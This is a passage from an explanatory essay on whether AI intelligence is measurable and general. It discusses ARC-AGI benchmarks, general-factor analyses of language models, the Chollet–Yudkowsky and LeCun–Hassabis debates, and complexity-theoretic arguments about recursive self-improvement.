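Early results on the third test seemed to support them. Researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to develop a *harness*, software that manages a model's notes and past moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% in yet another game. The foundation concluded that the harness contained the researchers' insight into certain kinds of game.

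Critics replied that the official set-up understated what the models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Chollet answered in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software written for the test. This rule is sensible, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

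*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happens, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games, but a high score there means little, since a program released by the foundation gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

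Astra's result is much harder to dismiss, because it came from hidden games that were designed to differ from the public ones. Within each game, Astra learned from less experience than most people need. But the number of actions measures only part of what Chollet's formula counts. It leaves out what a model learned before the game, including any practice on similar games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it also leaves out computation between moves. A model can therefore get a perfect score by thinking for a very long time about each action.

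The contest entries have the same problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics cards. The system used a compressed language model with 176 billion parameters, and its running cost excludes the cost of training that model.

Systems that start with almost no knowledge come closer to testing Chollet's idea. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the test's own puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are far below those of the large models, so systems that learn from little data still have plenty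 of room to improve on these tests.

A more basic doubt is whether intelligence is only efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a person and a model can need the same number of actions for a task without forming the same ideas about it.

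### Whether a forecast needs efficiency

On Chollet's account, a company that raises a model's score by generating a million practice tasks makes the model more skilled but not more intelligent. Whether more computation makes a model more intelligent depends on how efficiency is measured. Chollet's formula leaves computation out, so a system that learns more from the same few examples by computing for longer does become more intelligent. That changes if the measure also accounts for computation, as ARC Prize does by plotting each score against its price.

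Most of the growth in effective compute comes from better hardware and larger budgets, so it is not growth in intelligence if intelligence means learning efficiently from both data and computation. Only better algorithms could count, and they save computation but not necessarily data. An intelligence explosion in this sense would require machines to keep discovering ways to learn more from less data and computation. Chollet had already argued against such an explosion in a 2017 essay.

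However, to forecast what machines will do to the world, we need to know only what they can do. A machine that needs a billion practice designs to learn to design better processors can still design them, and its owners pay for the practice only once. Skill gained through this much practice can also produce new knowledge. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers see such proofs as the work of systems that can search exhaustively once someone has formalised a problem. The organisers' next test, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas.

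Genewein and colleagues expect large effects even if capabilities stop improving. They assume that running costs fall fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", because mental work would become a cheap, standardised product. The ARC Prize Foundation largely agrees about the economic effects. It thinks today's methods can automate any field where a model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly, though often at great expense.

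Efficient learning matters more to a forecast when the work involved offers little experience to learn from. A model can practise programming millions of times, but nobody can train millions of full-sized AI models to see which design works best. AI research includes both kinds of work. Machines that gain their skill through extensive practice could speed up the coding soon. But if they need thousands of full-scale training runs to learn which ideas are worth trying, people would still have to choose the ideas, or progress would have to wait for the runs.

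## Whether there is one general ability or many separate ones

Skill at choosing research ideas might improve automatically as models get better at coding, or developers might have to train it separately. Forecasts that treat intelligence as one number assume that such skills rise together. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the same assumption holds for people, and researchers have recently applied psychologists' statistical methods to AI models.

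### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for tests whose scores are unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation in people as 0.45 to 0.50 across many kinds of test.

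Spearman proposed that every test depends partly on a single general factor, *g*, and partly on something specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*. If only *g* connects two tests, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for memory. The tests would then have the following correlations.

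| | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.56 | | |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the measured correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores (how much people differ) that *g* accounts for. In this example, *g* accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary, 25% in memory and 44% on average. In real studies of people, it typically accounts for 40 to 50%.

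Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that *g* scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that *g* predicts educational attainment and job performance. But two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than *g* alone would predict, so there must be narrower abilities too. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which most major intelligence tests now follow, arranges abilities in three layers. *g* is at the top, and below it are about 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing and short-term memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) puts the number of narrow abilities in the bottom layer at more than 80.

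### The same correlations without a general ability

A general factor in test scores doesn't prove that the brain has a general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, unrelated elements, later called *bonds*, could produce the same correlations. Suppose a mind has thousands of bonds whose strengths vary independently. The vocabulary test draws on a random 64% of them, the puzzles on 49%, arithmetic on 36% and memory on 25%. Any two tests share some bonds, and their correlation is the square root of the product of their percentages. For vocabulary and puzzles that is √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, and this and all the other correlations match those in the table. We therefore can't determine from the correlations alone whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

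Two newer theories also explain the correlations between test scores without a single cause. According to *mutualism*, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading adds new words. According to *process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, nearly every test requires a few shared processes, such as controlling one's attention, so a weakness in one of them lowers scores on almost every test.

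If *g* is a single cause, engineers could make a machine better at every skill by improving its equivalent of *g*. If Thomson was right, they would have to improve thousands of separate things. Under mutualism, improving one ability would gradually improve others. Under process overlap, removing one shared bottleneck would help with most tasks at once.

### Brain size and mental speed

If *g* were mainly processing power, people with larger or faster brains should score much higher. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. Volume therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variance in scores.

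Reaction speed is a better predictor of test scores. In 2001 Ian Deary and colleagues compared the reaction times and test scores of 900 Scottish adults in their fifties. People who reacted faster tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.31 when they only had to respond to a signal and 0.49 when they had to choose between four buttons. Speed at choosing accounts for about 24% of the variance in scores, though quick choices may partly reflect good attention and not just fast neurons.

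These results count against the idea that differences in processing power explain most differences in ability between people. They don't show what a large increase would do, because healthy adult brains rarely differ in volume by more than a factor of two, while AI models differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more. Across 577 language models, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and general ability, so the number of parameters accounts for 29% of the variance in ability. Ability rose steeply up to about ten billion parameters and slowly after that.

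### AI models as test subjects

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The first results conflicted. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word, so improving one ability may harm another. However, a three-factor statistical model fit the data poorly, and 29 language models is a small sample for such an analysis.

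Ilić and Gignac gave 12 tests to 591 models. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a single factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variance. They had expected four narrower abilities below this factor but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. All their tests used text, which makes high correlations more likely, but the verbal parts of human intelligence tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

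Later studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports such a factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer examined 19 models on five benchmarks, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed a larger and more varied set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
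|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor: 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor: 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | One factor: about 50% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods and a general factor looks stronger when the tests are few and similar. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the early disagreement partly to using tests that were too similar.

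Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which predicts a model's score on that benchmark from its index value. Harder benchmarks can then be used to measure models that have nearly perfect scores on the easier ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162.

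A single number summarizes AI models' benchmark results reasonably well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between model rankings on two benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between rankings on benchmarks of different types. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

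### A shared ability or shared progress

These correlations could exist without any shared ability. Newer cars tend to have better brakes, better radios and lower fuel consumption than older ones, but no general factor inside the car causes all three. Engineers worked on each separately. AI companies likewise release models that improve on their predecessors in many ways at once.

Krakauer tested this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each model's scores. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain only part of the factor. But the correction can't separate a shared ability from shared resources, because at any given date a richer company can afford more of every kind of training.

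He also removed the general factor, after which seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative and the average correlation was −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but most of it is an arithmetical effect. When five tests have nearly equal loadings, what remains after removing the general factor must add up to about zero for each model, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The remaining positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. In the four newest models for which he had complete data on four benchmarks, the general factor's share was only 64%, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

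Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

Epoch AI's data also contain a weaker second factor. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. That focus apparently did not also produce exceptional mathematical ability, which slightly favours the contingent world, although the factor was only borderline significant.

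A better test would be a new kind of task that no developer had trained for. The ARC-AGI-3 games came close to this when they first appeared. Models that did well on many other benchmarks failed almost completely on the games, so high scores elsewhere did not carry over to them. GPT-6 Astra's later success may reflect either a broad improvement or practice on similar games.

### The ten-domain score

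A strong general factor is compatible with large gaps in ability. Factor analysis measures how models differ from one another, so it can't detect an ability that all of them lack. Finding such gaps requires comparing models with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this across ten domains adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Each domain counts for 10%, so a system that reaches the human level in all ten scores 100%.

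| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

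In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models, so the totals no longer describe current AI. The method is still useful because it separates abilities that a single index would merge. GPT-5 reached the adult level in mathematics but could not retain what it learned from one session to the next. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps, but that lasting memory needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

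The total depends heavily on how one combines the domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average can hide severe weaknesses. Averaging treats domains as perfect substitutes, so excellent mathematics can compensate for having no lasting memory. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both models zero. Multiplication better fits a job that requires every ability, while averaging better fits one that a team can divide among specialised systems.

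Newer models are still uneven. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the model's scores as 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. These percentages are not directly comparable, since one test may be harder than the other. But most office workers use a computer competently and could not solve any of the mathematics problems, so the model's mix of abilities is very different from a person's.

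### No free lunch

Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence. They often cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. According to these theorems, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

A sequence of four coin flips shows why. There are 16 possible sequences, and two of them start with three heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all 16 are equally likely, the first three flips contain no information about the fourth, and every method of guessing is right half the time.

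Chollet used this theorem in his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular kind of problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, so there is no general ability for a machine to increase without limit.

Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters in our world, where problems are not all equally likely. If a coin has landed heads a million times in a row, it is much more likely to land heads again than tails. Some methods can use a wider range of such patterns than others. The table adapts his examples to show how often three methods would guess the next flip correctly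 in the long run.

| Method | 73% heads | 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | All sequences equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Guess whichever side has come up more often | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Also look for repeating patterns | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

The last column illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. In the other columns, each method does at least as well as the one above it, so it is more general in a practical sense. Solomonoff's predictor, with its universal prior, extends this progression to all computable patterns. Yudkowsky's reply therefore defeats the argument from the theorem, though it doesn't show how far or how quickly engineers can move along the progression.

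### Octopuses, geniuses and civilisation

Chollet's other arguments do not depend on the theorem. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, because human brains have built-in expectations about hands, eyes and a mouth. Yudkowsky answered that people can learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, though they did not evolve to do either, and could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console. A mind may need some experience with a new body, but not necessarily a lot.

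Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power or solve most of the world's great problems, so a machine with a superhuman brain might not either. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain design, and no genius has a brain a hundred times larger than normal. The achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to what humans could do. This is a good reason not to treat human variation as a limit, but not evidence that a much larger machine would be equally impressive in every field.

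Chollet's strongest point is that most human problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in books, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of human generality is that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. But no individual could have got there alone, so the example also supports Chollet. Yudkowsky replies that a single machine might do the work of a civilisation, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go when it took three days to match the knowledge humans had accumulated. They disagree mainly about whether this extends to fields without clear rules and unlimited practice.

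### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

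LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that being able to do something in principle is not the same as doing it efficiently. A person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly slow at most of them. His example was the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible signals, and the number of ways to sort these signals into two groups is 2 raised to the power of that number. A brain's connections can store only enough information to represent a vanishingly small fraction of these groupings.

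Both arguments prove less than they seem to. An old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, so universality in Hassabis's sense doesn't distinguish intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. Almost all of LeCun's ways of sorting signals are random lists that nobody would want to learn, and the argument from no free lunch has the same weakness. What matters for forecasts is how efficiently a system handles the problems that actually arise, and neither man offered a measurement of that.

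### Which forecasts need a single ability

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines to outdo people at only one activity, the design of machines. A system that was bad at poetry, persuasion and driving could still start one if it was good enough at AI research. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* similarly treats the automation of AI research as a separate milestone, which AI might reach before it can do most other jobs.

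Other forecasts do fail if there is no single ability. Extending the trend line of a capability index would not reveal when machines will be able to do every job, because the index may omit abilities that some jobs require. A system that proves a famous theorem might not be superhuman at running a company or planning a war. The claim that machines will soon be as far above us in all respects as we are above chimpanzees requires either a shared ability or rapid progress in each separate one.

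Machines that were good only at AI research might produce that progress by training a new system for each missing skill. In Epoch AI's contingent world, each new system would require data and computation, so capabilities would keep broadening only while someone kept providing both.

AI research requires several skills, including writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If coding takes 60% of researchers' time and machines make it instantaneous, research becomes at most two and a half times as fast, because the other 40% still takes as long as before. To speed research up further, machines must also improve at the remaining work, either because one ability underlies all of it or because developers train each part separately.

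## Whether a program can become more intelligent by rewriting itself

A machine that could do all of this research could also apply it to its own program. Some critics think that this could never make the machine more intelligent. Their case rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a version of the argument from Twitter, which has four steps:

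1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world.
2. A program that predicts the world better has a higher Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A program without outside information cannot write a program more complex than itself.
4. Therefore it cannot write a program more intelligent than itself.

Years earlier, the data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney had included the third step in a list of arguments against self-improvement. He also asked, in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), whether anyone had a working model of a program that improves itself without an outside judge.

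### How much complexity a program can add

Taken literally, the third step is false. In a reply to Mahoney, Peter de Blanc (2008) described a machine that builds copies of itself and gives each copy the next model number. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so at some point in the endless series a machine must build one more complex than itself. However, the copies gain only the few bits needed to write a larger model number.

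Mahoney soon produced his own model, described in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). A goal is a function *G* that scores every possible output, and *P*(*t*) is the output of program *P* when limited to *t* steps. *P* has goal *G* if extra time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. Roughly, *Q* improves on *P* if both have goal *G*, *Q* scores higher at some time limit, and *Q* does not fall permanently behind *P*. A self-improving program *P*₁ writes an improved version *P*₂, which writes *P*₃, and so on without end.

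Anyone who has *P*₁ and the number *n* can produce the *n*th version by running *P*₁, then running the program it writes, and continuing until *P*ₙ appears. Writing *n* in a form that marks its own end takes at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 1 bits. Therefore

*K*(*P*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*P*₁) + log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n* + *c*

where *c* is a constant that covers the instructions for repeating the process. Mathematicians shorten this to *K*(*P*₁) + O(log *n*). Apart from the constant, the millionth version can be only about 30 bits more complex than the first, and the billionth about 41. Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

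In Mahoney's model, a program can improve forever while its complexity hardly changes. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and version *n* prints *n* × *t*. Each version scores higher than the one before, although they differ only in the value of *n*. Mahoney called his example program "rather trivial" and later conceded that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that does better when it has more time.

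### Better predictors can be simpler

The second step of the argument is wrong for most programs. A comment on *Contra Anton* gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, so it is shorter and more accurate. Adding megabytes of false information to a program can make it more complex and its predictions worse.

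The step would be nearly right for a program that was already the shortest possible at its level of accuracy, because no better predictor could be shorter. But the first AI that people write to improve itself is very unlikely to be the shortest program that accurate. It could improve by replacing clumsy rules with simpler ones, as physicists have often done.

### Legg's theorem

A very general predictor does have to be complex, as Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considers computable predictors with unlimited time and data, and says that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. His theorem holds for every number *n*:

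If *p* learns every computable sequence of complexity at most *n*, then *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*, where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n*.

The proof uses the sequence from Putnam's argument, made by running *p* and reversing each guess. This sequence is only a few bits more complex than *p*, and *p* never learns it. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one must be more complex than *n*, so the complexity of *p* can be at most a few bits below *n*.

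Legg also describes a predictor that is only slightly larger than this minimum. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and predicts the next bit from one that matches the data so far. Some of these programs never print another bit, and the predictor would wait for them forever if it did not store the number of programs that keep printing. That number takes up about *n* bits, and no general method can calculate it. The predictor's complexity therefore comes from this one number rather than from facts about the world.

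It follows that a closed program of 1,000 bits cannot write a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 2,000 bits without first writing an astronomically long series of versions. But in *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that although solving every problem up to a certain complexity requires a complex program, making a program more complex does not necessarily help it solve more problems, since the added complexity could just be random bits.

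Real programs are also far below the limit. Yudkowsky discusses the related problem of deciding which Turing machines eventually stop. A machine with 500 states might in principle decide this for all machines of up to roughly 500 states, but he would be astonished if it could do so for all machines of even 50 states. Individual sequences can also be much easier to learn than their complexity suggests. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns a sequence that starts with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever.

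Legg also concludes from his theorem that, above a certain complexity, there are predictors that learn all sequences up to that complexity, but nobody can prove that any particular one does. His argument uses a version of Gödel's result that any sufficiently rich and consistent mathematical system leaves some true statements unproved. Suppose a system could prove, for some large *n*, that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*. A short program could then go through all proofs in order, stop at the first proof of this kind and print the predictor. The program needs only the axioms, some instructions and the number *n*, so its length grows like log *n*. But the predictor it prints must have about *n* bits, which is a contradiction once *n* is large enough. Legg estimates that this happens at around *n* = 1,000, and he expects research on very general predictors to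 become mainly experimental.

### Hibbard's reply

The sequences that cause this trouble take an extremely large amount of computation to generate. Legg shows that a single short program learns every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to generate. After *n* bits, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each, goes through them in a fixed order, and uses the first one that matches the data.

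Hibbard argues in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that this covers everything that matters physically. He cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations in its history, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> exceeds that number when *n* is above 400. One short program can therefore learn any sequence our universe could generate. But the program would take too long to run, needing about 10<sup>241</sup> steps for a single prediction after 400 bits. Hibbard acknowledges that it remains an open question whether a predictor efficient enough to build could do as well.

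His reply replaces the limit on information with a limit on computation. Legg's proof still works if one counts running time, because reversing a predictor's guess takes almost no computation. Any predictor therefore fails on some sequence that takes barely more computation to generate than the predictor uses.

Hibbard turned this into a game in which an "evader" chooses bits and a predictor tries to guess them. He proved that a player with enough computing power to simulate every possible opponent eventually wins every round. In his experiments with much simpler players, each used a table of past moves to predict the other's next move, and winning a round enlarged the winner's table and shrank the loser's. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the memory. More computation can therefore give a player a decisive advantage even if its program is no more complex than its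 opponent's, at least if the opponent doesn't choose at random.

### AlphaZero and running time

Another common argument against self-improvement, like Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time. Yampolskiy presents it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. In this sense, no program can exceed its own abilities. Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

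AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, shows why the distinction matters. After one practice game it plays almost at random, and after 10<sup>20</sup> games it would be far stronger than any person. The rules, the training code and the number of practice games determine the trained player if the program generates its random numbers from a fixed starting value. As the comment on *Contra Anton* notes, the two versions therefore have almost the same complexity, because their shortest descriptions differ only in the number of games.

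Suppose the code and rules take up a million bits, and the trained network has 20 million parameters of 32 bits each. The network's file is 640 million bits long, but its complexity is only slightly above a million bits. Someone with the code has all the information in the network but can't play a good move without first running the training. The computation produced a strong player, which is the kind of gain people mean when they speak of a program improving itself.

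Some improvements only make a program faster, and these may soon run out. A compiler that speeds up other programs can also speed up its own code. Yampolskiy expects that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that it would stop improving after a few more passes. AlphaZero improved for much longer because each round of training also changed which moves it chose.

### Measures that count computation

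In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* as a measure of how long an object takes to compute from a short description. An object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, counting only programs at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A record of a million coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the record and prints it. AlphaZero's trained network is probably deep, unless an equally short program could produce it without all the training.

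Bennett also proved that no fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a tiny probability. But a deep object is not necessarily useful, since a long and pointless calculation can also produce one.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes *epiplexity*, a measure closer to useful knowledge. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. Roughly, it is the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among all models that run within a time limit. The total counts both the model and the bits needed to correct its predictions. The correction bits measure what still looks random to this observer.

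The difference is clearest for a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short starting value into bits that look like coin flips. Its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an observer without enough computing power to find the starting value learns nothing from it.

| Data | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Low | Low | Low |
| A million coin flips | High | Low | Low |
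| Output of a fast pseudorandom generator | Low | Low | Low |
| Many games played by a trained AlphaZero | Low for their length | Probably high | Probably high |

By this measure, a closed program can create information for observers like us, because computation can turn a short set of rules into data with a lot of learnable structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also gives practical ways to estimate the measure and reports that the estimates correlate with how well models do on later tasks. If that correlation holds up, epiplexity would suit forecasts of self-improvement much better than Kolmogorov complexity.

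### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is an even clearer case, because every theorem already follows from the axioms. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps with several proof-checkers within a day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

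In Kolmogorov's sense, this result added almost no information to what mathematicians already had. Given only the axioms, a proof-checker and the statement to prove, a short program could go through all possible texts in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first valid proof of the hypothesis. The shortest proof therefore contains hardly any algorithmic information beyond these inputs. But there are about 10<sup>301</sup> texts of exactly 1,000 bits alone, so no one could ever run this search. Mathematicians had the axioms and the statement for well over a century without finding a proof.

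Claude had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, so it was not a closed program. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also steered the search from a simpler setting towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what a machine could discover in isolation, but it strongly supports the claim that a discovery can be extremely valuable without adding algorithmic information.

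### What a machine has to observe

The complexity argument holds for facts that do not follow from what the program already contains. If someone flips a coin and hides the result, a machine can't learn it by designing a more intelligent successor, because the successor would also lack that information. The same is true of the safe's combination, the side effects of a new drug and the behaviour of a new chip. A machine has to look, ask or experiment to learn such facts.

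The bound does allow for this, because the complexity of a program's output can be as high as the complexity of the program plus that of its input, apart from a constant. The input can add far more information than the program starts with. Mahoney estimated that human genes contain about 10<sup>7</sup> bits of information and that an adult has learned about 10<sup>9</sup>, a hundred times as much.

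Mahoney defined "recursive self-improvement" as improvement without any information that was not available at the start, which excludes machine learning and human education. His argument is valid for this narrow class of machines, but forecasters are not predicting an AI cut off from new data, and Good's ultraintelligent machine could read, measure and build.

Even without new observations, a machine would have a lot of unused material. The comment on *Contra Anton* lists conclusions an AI could still draw from what it knows, recordings it could still watch, and plans it could still carry out. The recordings are outside information, but somebody has already collected them. The comment also counts running a million cooperating copies as self-improvement. The copies would add only a few bits of complexity, just as a billion identical computers are hardly more complex than one.

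### The abstraction barrier

A machine might also lack concepts rather than facts. Some researchers suspect that a model can recombine the concepts in its training data but cannot form fundamentally new ones, a limit called the *abstraction barrier*. The usual thought experiment is to imagine training a model only on texts written before Isaac Newton and ask whether it could arrive at his laws of motion and gravity.

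This experiment would be hard to carry out fairly because far less text survives from before Newton's time than today's models train on. A failure might only mean that the model had too little data. Telling a modern model to ignore Newton's physics does not work well either. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports that three models told to reason within Aristotle's physics succeeded in only 6 of 15 trials, because they kept using Newtonian ideas. GPT succeeded in four of its five trials, Claude in two and Gemini in none.

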